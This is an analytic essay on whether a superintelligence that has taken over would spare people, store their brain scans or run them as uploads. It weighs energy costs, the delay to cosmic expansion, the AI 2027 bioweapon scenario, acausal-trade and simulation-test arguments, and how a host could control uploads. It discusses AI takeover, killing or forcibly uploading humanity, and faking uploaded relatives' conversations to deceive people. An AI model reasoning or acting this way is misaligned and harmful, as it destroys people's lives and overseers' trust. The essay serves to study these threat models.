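If 8 billion uploaded people each needed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, on hardware that performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, each would use 1,000 watts and all of them together would use 8 terawatts. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's present power use at about 12 terawatts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. Running everyone as an upload would therefore take less power than people already use, and about 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> of the Sun's output.

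At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the power rises a thousandfold, to 8,000 terawatts, or 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> of the Sun's output. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of that output, so the power needed is less than 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless the power came from that sunlight, the waste heat would warm the Earth dangerously for people who still had bodies, so an agent would probably put the computers in space.

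If an emulation had to track protein complexes, it would need 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s per person by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. Running 8 billion uploads would then take the power output of about twenty Suns.

The formula also overestimates what the hardware can do, because it counts arithmetic and ignores moving data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processing power does. The human-scale Fudan simulation that Asimov Press describes ran 120 times slower than a brain. Running it at natural speed would take about 1.7 million graphics processors, if adding more didn't reduce their efficiency. At roughly 300 watts each, they would use 500 million watts for one person, half a million times as much as in the first example. The model also lacked most of a real brain's synapses. Hosting everyone this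 inefficiently would take about 10<sup>-8</sup> of the Sun's output, or up to 10<sup>-7</sup> with all the synapses. A superintelligence could surely do better, but even this would leave it nearly all of the Sun's output.

### Are uploads cheaper than bodies?

On today's hardware, uploads would not obviously be cheaper to keep than biological humans, although people often assume they would be much cheaper. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. The upload in the first example uses 1,000 watts, and one running at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s uses a million. To match the body's 100 watts, the hardware would have to become ten times as efficient in the first case and ten thousand times as efficient in the second.

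But a body needs its 100 watts as food rather than electricity, and crops usually turn less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into something edible, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of light. A body also needs air, water and a tolerable climate, which currently come from a planet warmed by the Sun. The sunlight that Earth intercepts amounts to about 22 million watts for each of its 8 billion people.

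| What the power supports | Watts per person | Share of the Sun's output for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| A human body's metabolism alone | 100 | 2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> |
| An upload at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 1,000 | 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> |
| Human civilisation's present power use | 1,500 | 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup> |
| An upload at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 1 million | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | 22 million | 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
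| An upload run as inefficiently as the Fudan simulation | 500 million | 10<sup>-8</sup> |

Whether an agent saves energy by uploading people therefore depends on what it would otherwise do with them. If it would otherwise leave the Earth in sunlight, uploads use less energy as long as emulating a brain takes less than about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If it would otherwise keep people in sealed shelters and grow their food under lamps, that threshold falls to around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a person in a shelter would use far less energy than an upload until hardware improved. The agent might also make food without crops, which would further reduce the energy needed for shelters.

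The large saving from uploading comes only when no biological people remain. If half of humanity uploads, the other half still needs a habitable planet, and the Earth takes just as much sunlight as before. So an agent that wants the sunlight has a reason to prefer that everybody uploads, including the people who would rather not.

### How far hardware could improve

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy used by ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. If each arithmetic operation erased 100 bits (an illustrative figure), an upload running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would need at least 0.3 milliwatts, about three million times less than in the first example. At that minimum, a power station of about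 2.3 megawatts could run uploads of all of humanity.

The energy floor applies to irreversible computing, which erases information as it runs. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the floor, but nobody has built a useful one on a large scale.

The same principle offers a way to check the more extreme estimates for the brain. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures per second. If a brain's computing is limited in this way, then a figure like 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s describes how much computing it takes to imitate the brain's chemistry, not how much the brain itself computes. It isn't certain that the principle applies here. Carlsmith and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed whether it does, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with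 Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*.

The minimum energy needed for computing falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at 2.7 kelvin. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be about a trillionth as warm, so the same energy could in theory power a trillion times as much computing. A very patient agent might store everyone now and run them then, extremely slowly, and the uploads would not notice the wait. But Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and other physicists have questioned whether waiting would help at all.

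### Storing people without running them

Storing a scan takes space but almost no power, apart from occasional checking and recopying. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human wiring map would take between one petabyte and 100 exabytes (10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> bytes), depending on how far the data is compressed, and two to three times as much with backups. The raw images are much larger. Imaging a brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres produces about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> three-dimensional pixels, or 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes each. The world had around 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, enough for the uncompressed scans of six people.

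Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold and still allow neurons to be traced. An agent could save more space by keeping only the list of connections and deleting the images. At one petabyte per person, 8 billion scans would still need about 500 times the world's storage, but building that much would be a fairly modest project for an agent with its own factories. Deleting the images is risky because nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs, and the connections alone might not be enough to emulate anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough raw data from the early scans to show structures inside the cell.

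Making the scans takes more resources than storing them. To image one brain in a year, the microscopes would have to output about 600 terabits of black-and-white data per second, or about 5 terabits per second after compression. A large data centre could handle that now. An agent that wanted to scan everybody in a year would need billions of times as much equipment. If preservation is good enough, it could instead fix the brains chemically, keep them cold and scan them over the following centuries.

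### Why a short delay costs galaxies

The energy needed to run uploads may matter little to an agent that wants to spread through space. The agent would lose more by starting its expansion late.

The expansion of space is speeding up, so light leaving Earth today will never reach some distant galaxies. Ord calculates that anything starting from here now could affect at most a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year, so each year of waiting puts around three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%.

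In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. The proportions stay about the same for slower ships, down to roughly 2% of the speed of light, but they depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Stars also burn fuel while an agent waits, but Ord thinks this loss would be insignificant if the agent could use even a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, since starlight carries away very little of it.

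Uploading could cause such a delay because an agent starting on Earth would use its first factories to build more factories, and later to build the ships. If it paused near the beginning to look after people, every later step would be delayed by the same amount, including the launch of the last ship to the most distant galaxy.

Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars, so giving humans the whole Sun forever would use at most one part in 10<sup>21</sup> of them. At a loss of one part in 5 billion per year of delay, an expansion that starts a thousandth of a second late loses more than that. An agent with these priorities should therefore care far more about how long it takes to get people out of the way than about how many watts an upload uses.

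### Earth, shelters or uploads

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that has seized power and keeps some small motive to spare people. Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing them by the resources each would use. Preserving the Earth's environment would use the most, because the AI would have to hold back its industry or move it into space. Keeping people alive in shelters while it boils the oceans would use less, and keeping them only as uploads would use the least. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could ever reach, and uploads would need perhaps a trillionth or less. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

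At Ord's rate, a billionth of the reachable galaxies corresponds to a delay of five years, and a trillionth to less than two days. Greenblatt's guesses about timing are reasonably consistent with this. He expects that building shelters and moving people into them would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably less than a month. He thinks leaving the Earth intact would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

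Greenblatt had written in an earlier discussion that keeping people alive physically would cost only one to a thousand times as much as uploading them. A commenter on the post quoted this estimate to him and found it implausible, arguing that feeding and housing people for generations must cost vastly more than storing them "on ice" without running them, and waking them if anyone ever offers to pay for it.

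Greenblatt replied that long-term upkeep hardly matters to a patient AI, which could give humans an entire star after a few decades for far less than 10<sup>-20</sup> of the resources it could reach. The main burden on the AI is delay, whether it spends the time building and filling shelters or gathering people and scanning them for upload before they die. He thought the two delays looked comparable. The commenter largely accepted this and agreed that leaving humans one star was not a big deal, but pointed out that a small fraction of the universe can still be a lot of galaxies.

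Greenblatt seems right about which cost is largest. The earlier figures also suggest that his range is sensible. If shelters cause a month's delay and uploads cause two days', uploading makes the delay about 15 times shorter. But there is very little evidence for either duration. Preserving 8 billion brains in a month would mean preserving about 3,000 every second, and if each one took an hour, 11 million machines would have to work around the clock. An AI that is about to take the planet apart could perhaps build that many, but it might find it harder to collect people who are hiding from it.

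The delay could also be much shorter than the time uploading takes. An agent might spend its first years designing better ships, as Ord's argument suggests it should, and uploading people during that time would not delay it. Uploading would also cause no delay if the agent left the Earth alone and built elsewhere. It would already have given up the planet's resources, and volunteers could upload over decades using some electricity.

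These losses look small only to a patient agent with no close competitors. An impatient AI might value what it can do this month far more than anything it could do in a distant galaxy, and Greenblatt notes that it could then lose much more than one part in a million by pausing for a month. It would also care more about the Sun, the only star nearby. A pause could be even worse in an industrial race between several AIs. If their factories doubled in number every month, an AI that stopped for a month to shelter people would end up with half as many factories as a rival that didn't, while one that stopped for two days to preserve people's brains would fall behind by less than 5%.

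## What a superintelligence could gain by uploading people

An agent that cares nothing for people might still upload them if it gained something by it, and the gain could be very small, since a patient agent would lose so little. But most of the possible gains come from having a record of a person or from having the person out of the way, and a stored scan provides both without the electricity needed to run it. Each gain therefore has to be judged by whether the agent would lose anything by never running the scans.

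### The memory bank in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, agree to build a joint successor called Consensus-1, which their governments believe will serve both countries. At first, it treats people generously. They lose their jobs but receive a luxurious income and enjoy new kinds of entertainment. To take the land they live on, in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival".

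Nobody in this ending lives in a virtual world. By 2035 Consensus-1's machines have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun, and the human scans are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of plants and animals. Consensus-1 has the land, faces no resistance and still has whatever information the brains contained. It could run the scans later if it found a reason to. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices and approve of everything, so it even has a substitute for human company.

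This is a story, told with the caveat that guessing such an AI's strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Scanning people would also be hard. Even the surveyed physicians' cautious estimate assumed preservation within minutes of cardiac arrest, and robots could hardly reach billions of bodies that fast. An AI that wanted usable scans would probably have to collect people before killing them.

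### Land, peace and knowledge

The most obvious gain is that a superintelligence could use the Earth freely once nobody had a body to feed. But it would get the same land by killing people, so wanting the land might give it a reason to get rid of them, but not to run their uploaded minds afterwards.

The land also loses value as the agent grows. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, guesses that once an AI has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would gain only about 10<sup>-12</sup> of its resources by killing humans, because sparing them only requires leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Earth's actual share of sunlight is closer to 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, but this hardly changes the argument. He adds that scanning brains takes a lot of resources for a young AI, so it may have to keep people alive until later, when their atoms matter less. A commenter answered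 that preserving brains chemically or by freezing should take few resources much earlier.

Offering to upload people could also reduce resistance while a superintelligence is still taking over and humans can threaten it. People who expect centuries of healthy life in a world of their choice are less likely to attack its power stations. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the related point that killing fewer people may help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Uploading would have to be voluntary to have this effect, because rounding people up would provoke the resistance the superintelligence hoped to avoid.

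This benefit also depends on the uploads running, or seeming to. People still in their bodies would want to talk to relatives who had already uploaded. A program trained on a relative's messages might satisfy them for a few phone calls, so a dishonest superintelligence could store the scans without running them and fake the conversations until the last person had uploaded. There are also easier ways to keep people quiet, and *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which money and entertainment are enough.

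Human minds might also be worth studying. Chakrabarti (2025) revised an open letter to future AIs that Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and another co-author wrote in 2023. The new version argues that humans are a real example of an advanced evolved species, so data about them would be useful to an AI that later meets other evolved species. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers will also learn a great deal, and may discover reasons to want humans that it cannot think of today. Destroying humanity and later bringing it back might take more resources than preserving it.

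*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply to the 2023 letter, criticizes the letter for giving no calculation to support this comparison. It suggests that the argument might at best justify keeping a small breeding population as an example of the species.

A superintelligence would not need to upload everyone to learn how common a trait is. A random sample of roughly 10,000 people gives an estimate to within about one percentage point, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Chakrabarti thinks that a few people among the billions produce insights nobody could have predicted, and a sample would miss most of them. But a superintelligence that stored everyone's scan could search for these people later. It could also bring people back much more easily, so it would have little reason left to keep them alive in the meantime.

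A superintelligence would have to run an uploaded mind at least briefly to find out how it behaves, and being run may be worse for the person than being stored. With a scan, it could start the same person from the same moment a thousand times, change one thing each time, and stop each run once it had the result. The uploads would be running, but not in the way people hope for when they imagine moving into a virtual world.

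### Why uploaded workers would be worth little

People sometimes hope that a superintelligence would need human labour. *Positive visions for AI* describes a possible transitional period in which AIs are smarter than humans but robots are still clumsy, so people are economically valuable mainly for manual work. A superintelligence in that position would want its workers to stay in their bodies, because uploaded people could offer only their thinking, which it wouldn't need.

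Uploads could do mental work, but a superintelligence could get more done by using the same electricity to run more of itself. It might want a human opinion on what other humans will buy or believe, but it would have no use for one once no other humans were left. In *AI 2027*, people in a few niche industries still sell to the robot economy in 2029, while everyone else either pretends to work or doesn't work at all.

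### What aliens might want

Even if an agent has nothing to gain from people directly, aliens might reward it for keeping them, and an agent that spreads through space may eventually meet aliens. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* bases its case partly on the "grabby aliens" model of Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which expansionist civilisations are rare and so young that the light from their expansion has not reached us. Humanity would then be early, and others would appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model relies on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are as observers, but an agent could reject it and still think that it may one day meet aliens.

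proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity From a Malicious AI* (2021) reports Turchin's view that alien AIs would judge the trustworthiness of an AI from Earth by its earlier behaviour. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* develops this idea. An AI that killed its creators would look ruthless, and others might refuse to trade with it. An alien AI that was loyal to its own makers might even punish it. Sparing humans would be cheap insurance.

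Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs might not need such evidence because they might be able to inspect each other's minds. The essay replies that an AI would reveal its weaknesses by letting a stranger inspect its mind, and that a more advanced stranger could present a fake mind. Surviving humans would provide evidence without either AI having to open its mind to the other.

It is unclear how the aliens would check. The essay quotes a friend's worry that the AI could force people "to smile for the cameras", and acknowledges having no strong answer. Uploads would be even harder to check, because from outside, a computer full of contented people looks much like a computer doing something else, and the AI could fabricate their testimony. Uploading also takes fewer resources than any other way of sparing people, so it is the weakest sign of restraint.

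Chakrabarti suggests that aliens may be able to tell surviving humans from recreated ones, because they have picked up decades of radio signals from Earth or are watching it now. They would then catch an agent that scanned everyone by force, or one that stored everyone and started them up when visitors arrived. If aliens can't tell the difference, the agent could store people or forge them instead. Running uploads continuously is the agent's best option only if it expects aliens who can confirm that the minds have been running all along and who don't mind what happened to the bodies.

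Aliens might also want to buy human minds out of curiosity or kindness. Soares has acknowledged in online discussion that an AI might sell people's saved brain states to aliens, though he considers the possibility too exotic to mention every time he says that AI will kill everyone. A seller would want the scans to be complete and undamaged, but would have no reason to run them while it waited for a buyer. The wait could be long, since *AI 2027* predicts no aliens within fifty million light years of the galaxy's edge. Some people might still reach a virtual world if a kind buyer ran their scans.

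### Trading with agents it will never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. In the simplest case, two copies of one program are in separate rooms, and each can press a button that costs it one coin and gives the other ten. They can't send messages, but they run the same code, so either both press or neither does. If both press, each gains nine coins. Supporters of acausal trade think something similar can work between agents that are not copies but can predict each other well.

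The humans in the trade would live in other branches of reality, which exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is right. In some branches, people may build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle much of the universe. They could use a few planets to make whatever the AIs want in branches where people failed to do this, such as paperclips, on condition that those AIs spare the humans there. An AI might accept if it expects these people to keep their side of the deal and to predict correctly whether it keeps its own.

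Whether it accepts depends on how it makes decisions, and *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* considers three decision theories. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its actions cause, so it would spare humans only if that led to something it wanted. An agent that follows evidential decision theory prefers actions that would be evidence of outcomes it wants. It might spare humans as a sign that it is the sort of AI that gets along with others, or kill them as a sign that it is the ruthless sort that survives. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were choosing for every agent that uses the same procedure. It has the strongest reason of the three to spare its creators, if it wants similar AIs elsewhere to cooperate.

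Soares says in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people often mistakenly imagine agents of this last kind to be friendly to one another. An agent may be very good at acausal deals and still give nothing to anyone who can't offer it anything in return.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes a further objection from Soares about how much the winners could offer. Suppose, as Soares does, that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. The winning branches then have about 2<sup>-75</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>-23</sup>, of the total weight. On Ord's estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> reachable stars, winners who gave up everything could offer the equivalent of between 0.03 and 3 stars. That would provide plenty of electricity for eight billion uploads, but it would compensate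 an expanding AI for a delay of only about four millionths of a second, which is less time than it would take to scan people.

Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are so bad. He also argues that the winners could be a better-prepared civilisation that diverged from ours two hundred years ago, provided it was similar enough to think of the same deal.

Even rich winners might prefer to spend their planets on something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the winners would lose by giving planets up. Matolcsi answers that many people would happily give up a few distant planets to save another Earth, and that he intends to be one of them. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks it plausible that nearly everyone would have better uses for their resources, but notes that it could be enough for a tiny fraction of people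 to give some up. This seems right if the winning branches are not too rare, but if Soares is right about the 75 coincidences, no amount of generosity would help.

### Could its world be a test?

Matolcsi finds the deal easier to think about as a test. In his proposal, the winners run many simulations of civilisations about to build superintelligence. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the winners watch what it does. If it leaves people on Earth alone and commits to not harming them for at least a billion years, the winners reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that has just taken over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these tests.

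A simulated AI's behaviour would cause its reward, so this argument doesn't depend on unusual decision theory. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is in such a test. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*. It therefore gains on average if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi would also give an AI two planets if it found it necessary to kill everyone's bodies but ran their uploads in a virtual environment, provided his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of physical people. An AI that did this would keep nearly all of the Earth, so it could expect to gain about 2*q* at almost no loss. Ignoring delay, leaving the Earth alone is better for the AI only if 10*q* − (1 − *q*) is greater than 2*q*, so *q* must be above 1/9, or about 11%.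 Below that, an AI that took his offers literally would upload everybody by force. He could fix this by offering more for leaving the Earth alone, and he says that the numbers are made up and that he would raise the offer to cover an AI's losses from delay.

Turchin's list of promised rewards includes nothing for an AI that only stores scans of people. He thinks humans should announce that merely freezing everyone does not make an AI count as friendly. If such promises could influence an AI that doesn't care about people, they would be among its few reasons to run uploads instead of storing them.

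Under Matolcsi's rules, the AI has to commit itself before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real, and it fails if it starts testing this first. That excludes a strategy a cautious AI might try: storing everyone, making itself far more intelligent, working out the answer, and only then deciding whether people are worth running.

Soares sees no particular reason to expect that simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. In a later exchange with Matolcsi, he also argued that the simulators don't know which AI took over in the real world, so they have to spread their simulations over all the candidates. If they have *N* bits of uncertainty, and the AI assigns probability *p* to being in the real world, its probability of being in a simulation is only about *p* × 2<sup>−*N*</sup>. With 40 bits of uncertainty, that is less than one in a trillion. The simulators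 could make up for this only by running and rewarding an enormous number of AIs.

Matolcsi replied that a young AI would not know which AIs arise in the real world either, so it could not tell whether it was one of the real ones or one of the simulators' wrong guesses. This is a good reply for an AI that has only just taken over, but it weakens as the AI learns more. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the AI making a binding promise before it can check whether the promise was worth making.

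### Turchin's two per cent

Turchin has put numbers on these hopes. He thinks a young AI should give at least a 10% probability to being in a simulation and about 10% to meeting aliens. In each case, he gives a 0.1 chance that sparing humans would make some difference to the AI's survival. The sum is

risk removed = (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.02

so by sparing humans the AI would avoid a 2% risk to itself. In *Message to Any Future AI*, he compares this kind of benefit with the value of the atoms in human bodies. He considers both small, but the atoms far smaller.

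The 10% for a simulation is hard to defend or attack. Matolcsi's plan is meant to raise it above half, while Soares's formula would put it close to zero. The 10% for aliens looks too low if the grabby aliens model is right, since an AI that expands for billions of years would probably meet aliens, and too high if intelligent life arises so rarely that there is no one else in the reachable universe.

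These disagreements matter less because Greenblatt thinks uploads would take only a trillionth of a superintelligence's resources. If all four of Turchin's numbers were a hundred times too high, the risk removed would fall to two in a million, which is still two million times that share.

Turchin's 0.1 for whether sparing humans matters is a more serious problem, because it counts only the cases in which sparing them helps the AI. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* mentions ways it could do harm, such as simulators who select for ruthless agents, or humans who side with a rival civilisation when it arrives. Suppose sparing humans helps in 10% of cases and harms in 9%. The risk removed is then 0.2%, not 2%. If the two were equal, it would be zero, and sparing people would not be worthwhile however few resources it took. Sparing humans seems more likely to help than to harm, though nobody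 knows by how much. Human descendants have an obvious motive to simulate this period of history, and an AI that spares people can still reverse that decision later.

Turchin's estimate compares sparing humans with killing them, but a selfish AI could also store them as data. A commenter objected to Turchin that an AI would lose little by wiping out living humans if it kept a few yottabytes (a yottabyte is 10<sup>24</sup> bytes) of genomes and brain maps in cold storage. If storage satisfied the aliens or simulators in nine out of ten cases where humans mattered, running people would remove only 0.2% of risk instead of 2%. That could still justify the electricity, but it would be a poor reason to expect uploaded people to have good lives, because the AI would only have to do the minimum it thought the aliens or simulators required.

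Another weakness, as a reader of Turchin's message pointed out, is that Turchin clearly has a motive to argue for human survival whether or not the argument is true, and an AI would know that. A superintelligence would presumably do its own calculation.

### Norms among powerful civilisations

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a broader reason for restraint. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate on the largest scale, which could include galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks one probably exists, because there are several ways it could: we may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite, or there may be many universes. Members of the host who never meet could still model one another's choices and adjust their own. Over time this might produce norms, as contact between countries produced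 the Geneva Conventions.

A superintelligence would have selfish reasons to follow such norms if its prospects depended on what more powerful agents thought of it. Bostrom does not claim that the norms would protect humans. He compares humanity to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open, and he warns that caring only about our own species may be objectionable. He also suggests that the norms may let members use some of their resources as they like, which an AI might take as permission to treat the humans under its control however it chose.

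*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out several conditions for the idea to work. Advanced civilisations must be roughly rational, able to coordinate and interested in what happens across the cosmos. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. Some civilisations might instead hide from everyone, lose interest in the outside world or sleep for billions of years until computing takes less energy. Where civilisations do meet, they may be able to enforce only what they can check at the border, and a computer full of uploads deep inside an AI's territory would be about the hardest thing to inspect.

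There is a little evidence on whether AI systems would reason this way. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) gave language models written principles based on cosmic cooperation and tested the models on 30 scenarios. Google's Gemini was easy to steer, but Anthropic's models mostly kept to local human concerns and OpenAI's to reducing suffering. The samples were very small, and the behaviour of present models is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

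Chakrabarti suggests that an AI might want a norm of sparing one's creators, for its own protection. Because nothing travels faster than light, an AI that spreads across a galaxy cannot closely control the agents it sends out, and some may drift away from its goals. If it spared its own creators, it would help establish a norm that its creations might later apply to it. Keeping its creators switched off in a memory bank would set a precedent for its successors to do the same to it. The AI could also try to build loyalty into its successors directly, and it would probably trust that more than the norm.

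### Which gains need a virtual world

| Possible gain | Would a stored scan be enough? | What the gain favours |
|---|---|---|
| Land and matter | Yes, and so would killing people | Removing everyone, willing or not |
| Less resistance | Only if people believe the uploads are running | Allowing volunteers to upload while humans can still fight back |
| Knowledge of an evolved mind | Mostly, with short runs for experiments | Scanning a sample or everyone, with or without consent |
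| Labour | No | Keeping people in their bodies for a while |
| Selling minds to aliens | Yes | Scanning everyone and storing the scans |
| A good reputation with aliens | Only if they cannot check | Leaving people alone, or letting them upload if they choose |
| Rewards from simulators or acausal trade | Not on Matolcsi's terms | Leaving the Earth alone, or uploading everyone by force if a test seems unlikely |
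| A precedent for its own successors | No | Treating people well, in bodies or as uploads |

Avoiding resistance is the only gain that clearly gives a superintelligence a reason to offer uploads to people who want them, and that reason lasts only as long as people are dangerous. Wanting land or scientific knowledge would give it a reason to scan people whether or not they agreed, but no reason to provide a pleasant world afterwards. A superintelligence with no concern for humans would therefore probably gain the most from a plan close to the one in *AI 2027*, in which it scans everyone and runs none of the scans until a buyer appears. It would run uploads for the uploaded people's benefit only if it thought that somebody powerful was watching, could see inside its computers and cared about the people there.

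## Whether uploaded people could threaten it

A superintelligence that could host uploads with very few of its resources might still refuse if it expected them to become rivals. Writers on uploading often expect uploads to overtake biological humans, but most of their forecasts assume that uploads arrive before any superintelligence and control the computers they run on. Uploads hosted by a superintelligence would instead run on machines it controls.

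### Why uploads might overtake people in bodies

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a scenario in which scientists learn to emulate brains before they understand them well enough to design an artificial mind. Uploads would then be the only software that could replace human workers in most jobs, and they would have the large advantages of being able to run on faster hardware and copy themselves.

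Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) therefore considers it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Hanson estimated that, on optimistic assumptions about tiny mechanical computers, a moderately fast upload with a physical body that could keep up with its thoughts might be 7 millimetres tall, think and move about 260 times faster than a human, and use 16 watts. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) points out that even a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month every year.

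Copying could matter even more. A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, while a copy starts with all of the original's training. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If nobody stops her, she keeps copying herself until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest she will accept. Many of her competitors lose their jobs, and she and her copies make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* concludes that a single upload could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers. It also casts doubt on Hanson's later prediction that some biological humans would live on their investments in the upload economy, since uploads that clever should be able to find a way to take that income too.

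Uploads could also experiment on themselves. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes making thousands or millions of copies of an upload, trying a different teaching method or change to the emulation software on each, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expects most software changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the next round would start from those.

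His larger concern is what he calls superorganisms, groups of copies whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group. Copies made from the same saved state begin with the same loyalties, and if each agrees to be deleted soon afterward, none has time to change its mind. Human conspirators can rarely trust one another that much. A superorganism would also be hard to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker wins but loses 90% of its population, which would be a disaster for ordinary people but routine for a group that deletes and replaces its members every day.

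Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) write in *Uploading Brain into Computer* that brain emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence. They want the world to choose the first person to upload much as NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers between 21 and 65 who are compassionate, not very interested in power and have never been convicted of a violent crime. The finalists would live together while researchers watched them. Ideally, a team of AI safety researchers would upload at the same time, in case one of them went rogue.

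"Inevitable" is too strong. Feygin and colleagues expect the upload to have a perfect memory, but an emulation that works as the original brain did would forget as it did. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* notes that human working memory holds only four or five items at once, and adding hardware would not by itself change that in an upload, because somebody would have to redesign the emulated circuits. Sotala thinks such a redesign may be harder for an upload than for an AI. Programmers can build an AI to be easy to modify, and it may be able to read its own design documents, whereas nobody designed the brain or documented it.

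Uploads could overtake people in bodies by running fast, copying themselves and editing themselves. A superintelligence is probably software too. If so, it can already do all of this, and it starts from a much higher level. It also doesn't have to use computing power to imitate biology, so it should get more thinking out of the same hardware. These advantages would therefore not let uploads overtake a superintelligence unless they got far more hardware than it had.

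### What a host can do to an upload

Whoever runs the computer can pause an upload, slow it down, read its state, change it or delete it. A host that suspected a plot could pause everyone involved and investigate for as long as it liked. It could then restart them from copies saved before the plot began, so they would remember nothing about it.

Slowing people down would be less drastic. Suppose the host thinks a thousand times faster than a human and runs its uploads at a thousandth of normal speed. For every second that passes in their world, the host has a million seconds of its own time, or nearly 12 days, to decide what to do.

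Reading an upload's state is easier than understanding it, since a person's intentions are not obvious from a list of synapse strengths. But Shulman describes checking a saved mind's loyalties by putting copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. A superintelligence could do this to applicants before admitting them, or to residents who worried it. It could easily abuse such powers, but with them it would have very little reason to fear uploaded people.

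The LessWrong essay *3. Uploading* argues that uploads would be extremely dangerous. One commenter responded that people could power down the troublemakers, or at least copy them less often. Another suggested that researchers with full access to an uploaded brain might be able to make it more trustworthy than an AI, but admitted that experimenting on a human mind in this way would be dystopian.

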